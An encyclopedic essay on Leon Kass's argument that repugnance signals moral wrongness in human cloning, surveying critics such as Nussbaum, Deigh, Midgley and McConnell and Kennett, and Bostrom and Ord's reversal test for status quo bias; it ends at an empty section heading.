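# The Wisdom of Repugnance: Leon Kass's Argument from Disgust and Its Critics

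## Kass's 1997 argument against human cloning

The wisdom of repugnance is the idea that strong and widespread revulsion at a practice is evidence that the practice is wrong, even when the people who feel it cannot say why. Leon Kass's essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, in the June 2, 1997, issue of the American magazine *The New Republic*, gave the idea its name and called for a legal ban on human cloning. "Repugnance" is Kass's word; other writers speak of disgust or, informally, the "yuck factor". The essay set off a long dispute among philosophers, lawyers and psychologists because it raised the much wider question of when, if ever, a strong feeling without an argument behind it should count in a moral decision.

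### Dolly and the federal commission

Kass was responding to the birth of Dolly the sheep, which Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Britain announced in February 1997. Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The method, nuclear transfer, starts with a mature but unfertilized egg. Scientists remove the egg's nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's hereditary material, and replace it with the nucleus of a specialized cell from an adult animal, in Dolly's case a cell from a ewe's mammary gland. The hard part was resetting that cell's DNA so that it could once more direct the growth of a whole animal. The egg then develops into a genetic copy of the adult, in effect a much younger twin. In the longer, law-review version of his essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), Kass reports that the team transferred 277 nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and obtained one live lamb.

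President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning research and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of eighteen scientists and non-scientists, ninety days to report on the ethics. Kass testified before the commission in March, and his essay appeared while it was still deliberating. Later in June the commission called any attempt to clone a human being morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended a federal prohibition lasting three to five years. Its agreed reason was safety. Kass thought this far too little, because the commission would have no agreed reason to object once the technique became safe. He wanted an objection that would also apply to safe cloning.

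Kass had opposed human cloning since 1967. Born in Chicago in 1939, he trained as a physician and then took a doctorate in biochemistry at Harvard. As a young researcher at the National Institutes of Health, he wrote to *The Washington Post* in 1967 to attack a column by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had described the benefits of copying people with superior genes. By 1997 Kass was a professor at the University of Chicago and believed that his own field had become too permissive. He thought bioethicists had learned to analyze arguments and draft procedures but ended up approving whatever the laboratories produced.

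### The argument from repugnance

Kass begins with people's reactions to human cloning. The words he heard most often were "offensive," "grotesque" and "revolting," from believers and atheists, scientists and the general public, and opinion polls showed similar reactions. People recoiled from the thought of mass-produced look-alikes, of a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of herself or of her dead father, and of parents ordering an exact replacement for a child who had died. Most of them could not explain the feeling, but Kass did not hold that against them.

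Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though "not always for the better." His central claim is that in crucial cases, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom," which reason cannot fully state.

Kass supports the claim with six examples: father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He asks whether anyone can give an argument "fully adequate" to the horror of these acts, and says that being unable to give one would not make the horror suspect. He adds that people rightly distrust anyone who explains the evil of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding, since that explanation leaves out most of what they find horrible about it.

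Much depends on the words "fully adequate", because people can give reasons against the acts on Kass's list. One good reason against murder is that it kills a person who wanted to live. There are reasons even against the acts with no obvious victim. A text from the President's Council on Bioethics, the advisory body that Kass later chaired, explains the taboos on incest, bestiality and cannibalism as a defense of human dignity against voluntary self-degradation. So the six acts show that people can be more certain of a moral verdict than of any reason they can give for it. But the list, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later challenged, does not settle whether a verdict can stand with no good reason.

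Kass then places cloning among the six. He says it repels people because they "intuit and feel, immediately and without argument," the violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because it is strange or new. This step has the least support, since recoiling from a practice because it is new may feel exactly like recoiling because it is wrong, and Kass offers no test by which the person recoiling could tell the difference. He had once been doubtful about in vitro fertilization, too. In the title of a 1971 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, he asked whether babies made this way were "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn". By 1997 Americans were using more than two hundred assisted-reproduction clinics.

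In the last step of his argument, Kass treats repugnance as evidence. He reasons that if cloning is a "pollution and perversion" of human begetting, then horror is the fitting response to it, "and conversely, generalized horror and revulsion are prima facie evidence of foulness and violation." Prima facie evidence supports a conclusion unless something outweighs it or explains it away. Kass concludes that the burden of proof must fall "entirely" on those who would dismiss the widespread repugnances of humankind as timidity or superstition.

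The inference Kass introduces with "conversely" does not follow logically, because violations can call for horror without everything that causes horror being a violation. Horror can still be evidence of a violation if people feel it more often toward violations than toward harmless practices, and it multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two rates. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people recoil from 90 percent of true violations and 30 percent of harmless novelties. Horror then triples the odds. A practice that began with a 20 percent chance of being a violation (odds of one to four) now has about a 43 percent chance (odds of three to four), which is still less than even. Kass does not estimate how often people recoil from harmless things, though he admits in his remark about yesterday's repugnances that they do.

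### A weak claim and a strong claim

Readers of Kass have disagreed partly because the essay contains two claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that repugnance is some evidence of wrongdoing and deserves a hearing. Kass's phrase "prima facie evidence" supports this reading, as does his admission that revulsion is not an argument. In a 2013 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reprinted in The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass*, he similarly called repugnance "some kind of wake-up call" that something untoward is going on, and said that passions of this sort hold "the germ of insight". On this view, repugnance gives people a reason to investigate whether something is wrong but does not settle the question.

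The strong claim is that repugnance can settle a case for which nobody has an adequate argument. It rests on the passage about wisdom beyond reason's power to articulate, the "Not at all" after the six acts, and the closing sentence, "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder." On this view, a person who feels no horror has a defect, and the horror needs no further justification.

Kass's remark about the burden of proof falls somewhere between the two. The weak claim, that revulsion is evidence that could be outweighed, is modest. Putting the burden "entirely" on one side goes further, especially when he has just said that he is suspicious of people who try to "rationalize away our horror". A defender of cloning must then argue, but is already suspect for trying. If Kass needs only the weak claim, the defender should be able to meet the burden with ordinary evidence, for instance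 by showing that cloned children do well and that the revulsion fades once people know some of them.

Kass later trimmed the passage. The 1997 and 1998 texts both have "In crucial cases," which a reader can take to mean all of them. The wording is "In some crucial cases" in Kass (2001), *The Ethics of Cloning*, testimony to Congress that reprints a second essay from *The New Republic*, and in his 2002 book *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Dignity*. If repugnance is wise in only some crucial cases, a person needs a way to pick them out. Other changes in 2001 also soften the claim. The answer "Not at all" is gone, and the statement that repugnance at cloning belongs with the six acts, previously made flatly, now begins "I suggest." But he also cut the sentences about prima facie evidence and the burden of moral argument, which were the clearest statement of the weak claim. He may simply have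 been saving space, since he said that his emphasis in 2001 was "more practical."

According to Scientific American's *Making Human Hamburgers*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan coined "yuck factor", the common label for Kass's position, and Kass popularized it in 1997. If Kass did popularize the term, he did so without using it, since it does not appear in the 1998 text. His closest wording was a 2001 complaint that talk about cloning had gone from "Yuck" to "Oh?" to "Gee whiz" to "Why not?" within four years of Dolly's birth.

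### What the usual views leave out

Kass writes that repugnance "need not stand naked before the bar of reason," and he spends about a third of the essay trying to explain, as far as anyone can, what people find repugnant about cloning.

Kass thinks that most discussion of cloning misdescribes it before reaching any moral question. On what he calls the technological view, cloning is one more technique for assisting reproduction, neutral in itself, and its morality depends on the motives of those who use it, such as the parents' love for the child. On the liberal view, cloning is an exercise of the right to reproduce, and all that matters is whether the people involved consented and whether anyone suffered bodily harm. Meliorists, as Kass calls them, hope to improve the human stock and believe that healthy or gifted children justify the means.

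All of these views, he says, are "perfectly fine in their places," but each leaves out what it means to bring a child into the world. His own account starts from sexual reproduction. Every child comes from exactly two people and joins two family lines. Each child gets a chance mixture of their genes, and is equally related to both parents and identical to neither. Societies everywhere have based kinship and parental duties on these facts, and Kass believes that no society could replace them with a convention of its own choosing without great loss. He imagines a humanity that had always reproduced asexually and concludes that it could not have existed. He then asks whether cloning fulfills human begetting or perverts it, which no one can settle by looking at consent forms and health statistics.

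This is also where readers who reject Kass's background views will stop agreeing with him. Kass holds that procreation is the inherent purpose of sex, and he blames the sexual revolution, feminism and the gay rights movement for hiding it. Readers who think a loving single mother, or two fathers, can give a child everything it needs will not see the missing second parent as a violation, and Kass's description of nature will not give them a reason to.

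### The objections he could state

Kass's first objection is that any attempt to clone a human being would be an experiment on a child who has not consented and cannot. The animal work pointed to grave risks of deformity, and by 2001 Kass could cite cloned cows with heart and lung problems and cloned mice that grew obese. Nobody could ethically find out whether human cloning was safe, because finding out would mean exposing children to those risks. Some bioethicists replied that a cloned child could hardly complain, since it would not exist without the cloning. Kass answered that common sense sees a wrong in other cases where the child would not otherwise exist, such as when a parent knowingly passes on the AIDS virus in conceiving a child. The objection is strong, but most of its force depends on the state of the technique, and Kass criticized the commission's reasoning for the same dependence.

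His three main objections are meant to hold even for a healthy clone.

**Confused identity and kinship.** Kass argues that the cloned child would carry "a genotype that has already lived". He accepts that genes are not destiny and that a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson. But he thinks people would always compare the child with the original, and that the hope of a resemblance is the only reason to clone a basketball star. He also sees an inconsistency in his opponents' position. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who testified in favor of cloning, insisted that no one should be cloned without consent. If genotype is not identity, Kass asks, what harm does the donor suffer? (One possible answer is that people can have a say over the use of their cells, as they do over their photographs, without being identical to them.) Cloning would also confuse family ties, since a girl cloned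 from her mother would be her mother's twin sister, and the man she called grandfather would be her genetic father.

Kass argues that cloning turns begetting into manufacture. Parents who conceive a child in the ordinary way give life to another being out of what they are, whereas people who clone give life according to "what we intend and design". He says a maker stands above the thing made, however excellent it is, so a cloned child would not be its parents' equal. Commerce would make this worse, he adds, with companies selling eggs, wombs and the tissue of attractive donors.

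Kass argues that cloning is inherently despotic, even when the parents are kind. In his view, people who have a child agree to accept whatever child arrives, and so accept a limit on their control. He acknowledges that parents already push their children to live out the parents' own broken dreams. But most parents have hopes, he writes, while "cloning parents will have expectations," which they act on before the child exists.

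Much of this is prediction. Kass had no direct evidence of how parents would treat a cloned child, or how the child would bear the comparison, because there were no cloned children. The argument about manufacture depends less on prediction, but a child conceived by nuclear transfer would have the same abilities and rights as any other, and it is not clear why the method of conception should lower its standing. If Kass's objections succeed, they are enough to condemn cloning, and repugnance adds little. If they fail, he has only the strong claim to fall back on. Kass himself holds that they succeed in part and that we know the rest through feeling.

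### Why the line falls at cloning

Doctors were already fertilizing eggs in dishes and screening embryos, and the law professor John Robertson argued that cloning was a small further step under the same right to reproduce. Kass took this as proof of a slippery slope. A few years earlier, defenders of artificial insemination had promised that they could distinguish it from practices like cloning, but Robertson was now using the resemblance to justify cloning. Kass also argued that a right to have the child of one's choice by any means has no stopping point. He imagined an infertile couple who ask to clone one of themselves. Their doctor, who is part owner of the company, lists the drawbacks and then brings out a catalog of healthier and more talented donors.

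Kass distinguished gene therapy, which treats a patient, from cloning, which cures no one. He had "no ethical objection in principle" to correcting a serious genetic disease in the womb or before implantation, since the aim is to heal an individual who already exists, and the idea of health limits what the doctor may do. He regarded even changes to egg or sperm cells as less radical than cloning if their purpose was to prevent disease. Kass thought Robertson's standard, that a child should be healthy and "have good chances in life," set no limit, since being over eight feet tall would also give a child good chances.

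The distinction between healing an existing person and creating a new one is usable, and it does not depend on disgust. It is less useful for separating cloning from in vitro fertilization, which also creates a new person. Kass acknowledged the continuity between the two but said that cloning differed in essential ways, and he challenged those who disagreed to say where they would stop.

### The ban and what became of it

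In 1998 Kass wanted a permanent ban on producing cloned children, worldwide if possible. He also opposed cloning embryos for research, mainly out of prudence, but he offered scientists a bargain in which such research could go ahead only after an absolute and effective ban on implanting the embryos. By 2001 he had withdrawn the offer. He told Congress that a law against implantation alone would be unenforceable, because a doctor can transfer an embryo in private and no government would force a woman to end the pregnancy, and that it would also require the government to demand the destruction of embryos. He therefore backed HR 1644, a bill to prohibit human cloning from the first step. He conceded that a ban might prove to be a mistake, but said it would put "the burden of practical proof" on those who wanted to clone.

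President George W. Bush made Kass chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, a post he held from 2001 to 2005. In 2003, when the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Kass in the Firing Line* defended him against his critics, both men still wanted to outlaw all human cloning, for research as well as for birth. The House of Representatives passed a successor to the bill in July 2001, but the Senate never did, and the federal ban Kass sought did not become law. Several states acted on their own, including Michigan, which had already made human cloning a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison.

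The human cloning that Kass feared has not happened. As of spring 2026, scientists had cloned primates only from fetal cells, not from adult cells as with Dolly, according to Futurism's *Meat Space*. The same article describes an investigation by *MIT Technology Review* into R3 Bio, a startup whose founders reportedly hoped to grow "brainless clones" of the human body. Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones* reports that the company calls any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false." In 1997, Kass had already listed genetic duplicates kept in reserve for their organs among the prospects he found repellent. But a body that never had a brain could not suffer from a confused identity or from its parents' expectations, so most of the reasons Kass gave on behalf of a cloned child would not support revulsion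 at brainless clones.

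## Nussbaum and other philosophers on whether disgust can be trusted

Kass put the burden of argument on anyone who would dismiss a widespread repugnance. Nussbaum (2004) took up that burden in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of her book *Hiding from Humanity*. She does not object to emotion in law as such. In her view, emotions contain beliefs about their objects, and people can ask how an emotion arises and how reliable it is, just as they can with any belief. Anger and compassion sometimes pass that test, but she argues that disgust is never a good reason to make a practice illegal.

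### The six acts and the harm principle

Nussbaum points out that most of Kass's six acts fall under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that law may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others who have not consented. Rape and murder obviously cause such harm. So does father-daughter incest, because a child cannot consent, least of all to her own father, and so does sex with animals, because it usually causes them great pain. Eating human flesh normally requires killing someone first. If the person died naturally, eating the flesh is a gruesome form of mutilating a corpse, the only act on the list that she thinks might fall outside Mill's rule. She wants people to reflect and argue about that act, since a corpse is no longer a person. The harm caused by the other acts is ample reason to prohibit them, even for a legislator who feels no disgust.

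This reply changes one of Kass's examples. He wrote "father-daughter incest (even with consent)," but Nussbaum answers as if the daughter were a minor. An adult daughter who consents is the harder case. Nussbaum could say that a woman's consent to the man who raised her is rarely free, but she would have to argue for it. She does mention incest between adult siblings, which she says typically inspires no disgust, citing the lovers Siegmund and Sieglinde in Wagner's *Die Walküre*. An opera may be poor evidence of how people usually react. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, describe studies in which people kept condemning consensual sibling incest after they had run out of reasons.

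Nussbaum also overstates Kass's hostility to argument. She takes him to want a ban "without engaging in further reflection or argument," but his objections about identity, manufacture and parental control fill several pages. Her criticism applies to his strong claim about repugnance but not to those objections, which have to be judged separately.

### Which disgusts to trust

Nussbaum's best argument comes from history. People have felt widespread disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at the novels of James Joyce and D. H. Lawrence, and many still feel it when they see disabled or obese people in public. If Kass says the disgust was wise in all these cases, he is saying something monstrous. If he says it was misguided in some of them, he needs a criterion for telling good disgust from bad, and Nussbaum finds none in his essay. People have also failed to feel disgust at real dangers.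 Racism and sexism disgusted few people in societies where they were common, and sharp business practice can even win admiration.

Kass would face a further difficulty if he supplied a criterion for when to trust disgust. If the criterion described what makes an act wrong, people could apply it to cloning directly, and it is not obvious what their disgust would add. He would do better with a test of the feeling itself, such as whether it persists once people are familiar with what provokes it, but nobody could run that test on cloned people in 1997.

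The British judge Patrick Devlin traced the authority of disgust to a society's shared morality. In 1957 the Wolfenden Report, by a government committee, recommended that Britain stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture, "The Enforcement of Morals", arguing that a shared morality holds a society together, and that the society may therefore protect it by law just as it protects its government. He thought society should tolerate a vice until it provoked "intolerance, indignation, and disgust" in an ordinary reasonable person, "the man on the Clapham omnibus." On this account, a society teaches its members disgust, and their disgust is good evidence of what the society cares about most.

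Nussbaum replies that a liberal society does have a shared morality, made up of its citizens' basic rights and liberties, and that Devlin never shows why this is not enough to hold it together. He also does not show that disgust identifies the conduct that endangers a society, and disgust at interracial marriage plainly did not. Kass cannot use Devlin's answer, because he turns to repugnance precisely because he thinks the culture is corrupt. He cannot rely on evolution either, since a trait may have helped our ancestors survive without being a guide to right and wrong. The remaining ground for trusting repugnance is a belief in God, or in a nature arranged for our good. Nussbaum says such a belief cannot count as a reason in a liberal state unless someone translates it into terms that citizens of other faiths, or none, could accept.

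Kass could also defend repugnance as what remains of an older and sounder teaching, since he complains that one must now apologize for opinions that nearly everyone regarded twenty-five years earlier as "the core of our culture's wisdom." This defense brings him much closer to Devlin than Nussbaum allows. But it does not resolve her dilemma, because the older culture also taught disgust at mixed-race couples.

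### What disgust contains

Nussbaum thinks the fault lies in disgust itself, though the historical record might show only that people have misused it. She relies on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who defines disgust as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth. The object is a contaminant, which means it can spoil good food by touching it briefly. Disgust differs from distaste. In one experiment, Rozin's subjects sniffed two vials of the same decaying substance after hearing that one held cheese and the other feces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, and those who thought they were smelling feces found it repellent. Disgust also differs from a sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse to eat a sterilized cockroach. Many refuse to swallow one even inside a plastic capsule that would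 pass through the body undigested.

Contamination spreads by what Rozin calls laws of sympathetic magic. One is contagion, which leads people to refuse a kind of juice from then on after a dead cockroach has been in a glass of it. Another is similarity, which leads people to reject chocolate fudge shaped like dog feces even though they know it is fudge. Most of the things that disgust people everywhere, such as feces and corpses, come from animals. Rozin concludes that disgust maintains the boundary between humans and other animals. Nussbaum narrows this to the parts of animal life that people fear, decay and death, since nobody finds an animal's strength or speed disgusting.

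Nussbaum grants that disgust at bodily waste and rotten meat gives people rough protection against disease. The harm comes from what she calls projective disgust, in which people extend their disgust at bodily things to groups that do not have the disgusting properties. By treating others as slimy, smelly and half animal, a dominant group distances itself from its own mortality. German anti-Semites described Jews as parasites and bacilli. During the 2002 riots in Gujarat, India, Hindu nationalists circulated pamphlets that obsessed over the bodies of Muslims, and rioters raped Muslim women and burned them alive.

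Nussbaum would keep indignation in the law. Indignation involves the thought that someone has done wrong or caused harm, and other people can check that thought. They may find that the harm never happened, that someone else caused it, or that it mattered less than the angry person supposes. She accepts that indignation is often mistaken; slavery did not seem wrong to most of those who practiced it. But people can correct indignation by argument, whereas nobody can argue another person into finding bats disgusting. One can only describe the bat's greedy mouth and rodent-like body and hope the other person feels disgust too. In Colorado, supporters of Amendment 2, a ballot measure against legal protections for gay people, handed out pamphlets claiming that gay men ate feces and drank human blood. When they had to defend the measure in court, they talked about "special rights" instead.

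The legal scholar Dan Kahan suggested that progressives use disgust for better ends, such as opposing cruelty. Nussbaum rejects even this use, because disgust is directed at people and makes others want a racist out of sight when they should want him to reform. Her own disgust at American politics, she says, makes her dream of moving to Finland, while her anger makes her want to protest. She makes an exception only where disgust is itself an injury, as it is for people who have to live with a neighbor's stench or a prison's overflowing toilets. Disgust at what consenting adults do in private does not qualify, because the person who feels it has to imagine the scene first.

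### Deigh's defense of the emotion

In *The Politics of Disgust and Shame*, Deigh (2006) argues that Nussbaum has blamed an emotion for the faults of a political program. He begins with counterexamples to Rozin's theory, which ties disgust to reminders that we are animals. Pond scum and a pear that has turned into a heap of mold disgust people without reminding them of this. Potato bugs disgust people and caterpillars do not, probably because potato bugs are hideous. Corrupt officials also disgust people, though taking bribes has nothing to do with our animal nature.

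In Deigh's own account, disgust begins as a direct response to foul smells, sights and textures. Adults then teach children to feel it at whatever causes sickness, and later at depravity, which children learn to see as a sickness of character. People who identify strongly with a group also feel tainted when a fellow member betrays its ideals. If the ideals are good, this disgust can be useful, for example when public revulsion at graft leads to stricter rules on gifts to politicians. Deigh argues that Devlin's appeal to disgust is dangerous because conservatives like Devlin rank social solidarity above equality and individual liberty. In a society that has long kept a group down, ordinary people will have absorbed disgust at that group, and the group's members may feel it toward themselves.

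Deigh writes about Devlin rather than Kass, but his account has consequences for Kass. If people learn moral disgust from their society, their disgust is only as good as the norms they learned, and they cannot use it to show that those norms are right. Whether someone recoils from cloning may depend on whether they learned that every child should have a mother and a father. Deigh weakens Nussbaum's claim that disgust is bad in principle, but not her dilemma, because people did feel disgust at Jews and mixed-race couples, whatever the right theory of disgust is.

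### Surgery, suffragettes and ice cream

McConnell and Kennett argue that Kass's own work shows why he needs a criterion for when to trust repugnance. In 2002 he wrote that surgery involves "overcoming repugnance at violating wholeness," which surgeons rightly do to save the body from something worse. Kass therefore lets reason overrule repugnance at surgery but not at cloning, and he has to explain how to tell such cases apart.

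They doubt that he can. Kass assumes that he knows which parts of human nature people must protect, but people have always changed how they live, through farm animals, cities and supermarkets, and it seems arbitrary to stop at the point where conservatives feel disgust. Being natural doesn't make something worth protecting, since cancer is natural too. Kass also seems to expect repugnance at a wrong to feel different from repugnance at something merely strange, yet in some experiments a filthy desk or a hypnotic suggestion made people's moral judgments harsher. McConnell and Kennett themselves treat these results with caution.

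A third problem is that people disagree about what is disgusting, and their reactions change over time. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the militancy of the suffragettes was "little short of nauseating and disgusting." Few conservatives now feel that way about votes for women. In 1994 Kass himself objected to people licking ice cream in public. Opposition to human cloning fell from about 90 percent to 80 percent in the fifteen years to 2015, according to Gallup figures that McConnell and Kennett cite. That is still a large majority, but Kass can hardly base his argument on majority opinion. Most people once recoiled from interracial marriage, and majority acceptance of same-sex marriage would not change his mind about it.

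Kass never says what he means by wisdom, so McConnell and Kennett supply an account. They borrow the philosopher Karen Jones's distinction between tracking reasons and responding to them. A shark tracks its reasons because its instincts usually lead it to food, but it keeps taking baited hooks because it cannot question whether what it sees is prey. A trainee surgeon, by contrast, can recognize that disgust at blood and viscera, which generally keeps people away from disease, is out of place in surgery. The trainee discounts the disgust and in time stops feeling it. Gut feelings can be dependable after this sort of training, but nobody has had the chance to train theirs on a new technology. Disgust is also likely to be oversensitive, since for our ancestors eating bad meat was a worse mistake than wasting good meat.

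They add that, in psychological studies, the people others call wise are self-critical, open to other views and able to give reasons. Kass might reject this description, but he relies on what most people feel about cloning, so he cannot easily dismiss what most people think about wisdom. This part of their case is weaker than the rest because Kass says that the feeling expresses wisdom, and that could be true even if not everyone who has it is wise. A person can follow a wise custom without knowing the reason for it, although someone would still have to show that the custom is wise.

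### Feelings that turned out to be right

Sometimes a person's feelings are a better guide than any argument they can find. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can think of no reason against it, but he feels compassion and keeps helping Jim. If he had demanded an argument before trusting that feeling, he would have sent Jim back. McConnell and Kennett accept that Huck's compassion may be a better guide than his principles.

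So a person with no argument may still be right, but readers can see that Huck is right because they have the arguments against slavery that he lacks. McConnell and Kennett illustrate this with Emily, a character invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily drops out of a doctoral program in chemistry because she feels restless and sad. She thinks she is being lazy, and understands only later that the program never suited her. In McConnell and Kennett's altered ending, she later traces the same feelings to stereotypes about women that she has come to reject. Quitting now looks like a mistake, though it felt the same at the time. Huck also felt compassion for a man he had come to know, whereas disgust drives people apart and, in a slave society, was more likely to work against Jim than for him.

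Mary Midgley, a British moral philosopher, makes a more careful case for listening to disgust. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argued that a gut sense of repugnance sometimes reflects legitimate objections, which people can spell out in time and then endorse or dismiss. She reworked the article in *The Myths We Live By* (2003), using the example of mad cow disease, which apparently arose because the industry saved money by feeding cattle animal waste, including sheep's brains. Many people in Britain said that the industry had got what it asked for. Midgley finds in this remark the serious thought that anyone who exploits animals while ignoring their natural needs does wrong and should not be surprised when the animals fall ill.

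Midgley's historical example is stronger. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust and outrage at judicial torture and the abuse of animals, which most people took for granted. Others listened and gradually agreed, and the arguments and the political movement came later. Nussbaum could reply that Montaigne felt indignation at suffering, not disgust. Midgley does treat disgust and outrage as the same thing, so part of their disagreement is about what "disgust" means. The example is still a reason not to ignore a feeling just because no one has yet given an argument for it.

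Midgley claims less for disgust than Kass does. She says that disgust can come from unfamiliarity or chance associations, as a horror of cats may, and that people always have to examine what underlies it. In the case of biotechnology, she finds mainly respect for the boundaries between species. That may be a reason for unease about mixing the genes of different animals, but not for opposing human cloning, which doesn't cross a species boundary.

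The psychologist Jonathan Haidt offers Kass a different kind of support. He holds that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, which he considers "generally quite accurate," and that people reason afterward, chiefly to defend what they already feel. McConnell and Kennett observe that this view is close to Kass's, except that Haidt thinks moral truths are relative to a culture and come from consensus. If Haidt is right, cloning would stop being wrong once enough people stopped minding it. Kass dreaded that kind of acceptance, and quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!"

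Philosophers who trust intuitions usually start from easier cases than cloning. One ethical intuitionist, writing for Econlib (2009), holds that moral theories should begin with simple, concrete cases. Murder is such a case, whereas people in 1997 could only imagine cloning, often with the help of films about armies of look-alikes.

### How far revulsion can shift the odds

Much of this dispute depends on how often harmless things revolt people. With the made-up figures used earlier, revulsion tripled the odds of a violation. Suppose instead that 80 percent of grave wrongs and 40 percent of harmless novelties provoke revulsion, figures also invented for illustration. Revulsion then only doubles the odds. If 20 of 100 new practices are grave wrongs, people will recoil from 16 of them and from 32 of the 80 harmless ones. A practice that revolts people therefore has a 33 percent chance of being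 a grave wrong, compared with 20 percent for new practices overall.

That is prima facie evidence, and it would justify a closer look and perhaps a delay, but not a permanent ban by itself, since two out of three revolting practices would be harmless. From the same starting point, revulsion would make wrongness more likely than not only if fewer than 20 percent of harmless novelties provoked it. Nussbaum's examples and the likely oversensitivity of disgust are reasons to doubt that the figure is so low.

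Anyone who treats revulsion as evidence of wrongness must also treat its absence as evidence against it. On the same figures, four of the twenty wrongs and forty-eight of the eighty harmless novelties leave people calm, so the chance of a grave wrong falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent when people are calm. By that rule, free people in a slave society could have taken the fact that few of them felt horror at slavery as evidence that it was not a grave wrong. Kass could answer that such people had forgotten how to shudder, but he would already have to know that slavery was wrong to say so.

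## Bostrom and Ord's 2006 test for bias towards the status quo

Nussbaum asked Kass for a way to tell good disgust from bad. Many suspect that people feel revulsion at a new practice only because it is new. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a check for that kind of error, which people can use without first knowing whether the practice is wrong. The paper is about human enhancement, which means using technology to raise a healthy person's capacities above their present level, rather than about disgust. It focuses on the judgment that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. A footnote names Kass among the opponents of enhancement and adds that it is sometimes hard to tell whether he objects to the effects of an intervention or to the mere fact that people are exercising control.

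Bostrom and Ord accept that nobody can calculate the long-term effects of higher intelligence. People have to rely partly on intuition, as they do when they decide whether to marry or support a social reform. Removing a known bias from those intuitions may therefore help more than collecting more facts.

### Keeping what one has

Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. In one experiment they describe, researchers rewarded some students with a decorated mug and others with a large Swiss chocolate bar, then let them trade. About 90 percent kept what they had, although chance had decided who got which. This may not be an error, since the students could have grown fond of their mugs.

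Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of California electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose the service they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 percent chose their own service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

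Status quo bias seems to arise partly because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In one experiment, subjects read about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 of them for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When other subjects read that 400 people would die under the same program, only 22 percent chose it. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who overweight the losses tend to leave things as they are.

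These experiments give a reason to suspect that the bias affects moral judgments about new technology, but none of them concerns enhancement or cloning. The reversal test is meant to find out whether the bias does affect such judgments.

### The reversal test

When someone thinks that raising a quantity would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If the person thinks lowering it would also be bad, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. Bostrom and Ord say that if the person cannot explain this, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

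The reasoning depends on the idea of a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Anyone who opposes both a small rise and a small fall in human intelligence implies that its present level is a local optimum. But most quantities can take many values, few of which are local optima. Suppose a quantity has 100 possible values, 3 of them are local optima, and nothing has selected the present value. The chance that it is a local optimum is then 3 percent. At any other value, if a small decrease would make things worse, a small increase would normally make them better.

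Natural selection could raise that figure, because it tends to remove badly adapted values of a trait. Bostrom and Ord reply that an evolutionary argument succeeds only under four conditions. The trait must play the same role now as it did for our Pleistocene ancestors, its costs and benefits must trade off as they did then, evolution must have had time to find the best value, and the trait must affect human well-being as it once affected reproduction. Suppose the present value is certain to be a local optimum if all four conditions hold, and has a 3 percent chance otherwise. If each condition independently has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of a local optimum is about 43 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is only about 9 percent.

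The size of the heart relative to the body probably meets these conditions, but intelligence does not. Reading and abstract reasoning are far more useful now than they were on the savanna. A large brain needs a lot of energy, which was harder to get when food was scarce, and a baby's large head made birth more dangerous before cesarean sections. Evolution also favors whatever spreads genes, which can include cruelty and cheating.

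### Costs, risks and people who do not yet exist

An opponent can also appeal to transition costs. The metric system may be better than American units, yet the disruption of switching could outweigh the benefit to the United States. More intelligent children might likewise need new school curricula and harder games. Bostrom and Ord answer that a society would go through the transition once and benefit permanently. However, they accept the argument against increasing height. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, so the test does not favor every enhancement.

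Another answer is that the change is too risky. This works only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and Bostrom and Ord point out that the gains may also be larger than anyone foresees. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence could not have imagined science or music. Greater intelligence might also help people cure diseases and anticipate disasters, but it might help them build worse weapons too, which is one of the fears the paper lists. Deciding which effect would be larger requires the kind of intuitive judgment that the test was supposed to check.

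The remaining answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that morality concerns benefits to people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On this view there may be no moral reason to create people with higher intelligence. But those who hold it usually think it would be bad to select embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. Their reason for thinking so, such as the interests of the existing population, may also be a reason to select for higher intelligence. Existing adults would also be foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, so anyone who denies that a small increase would be good for them needs a reason.

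### The poisoned water supply

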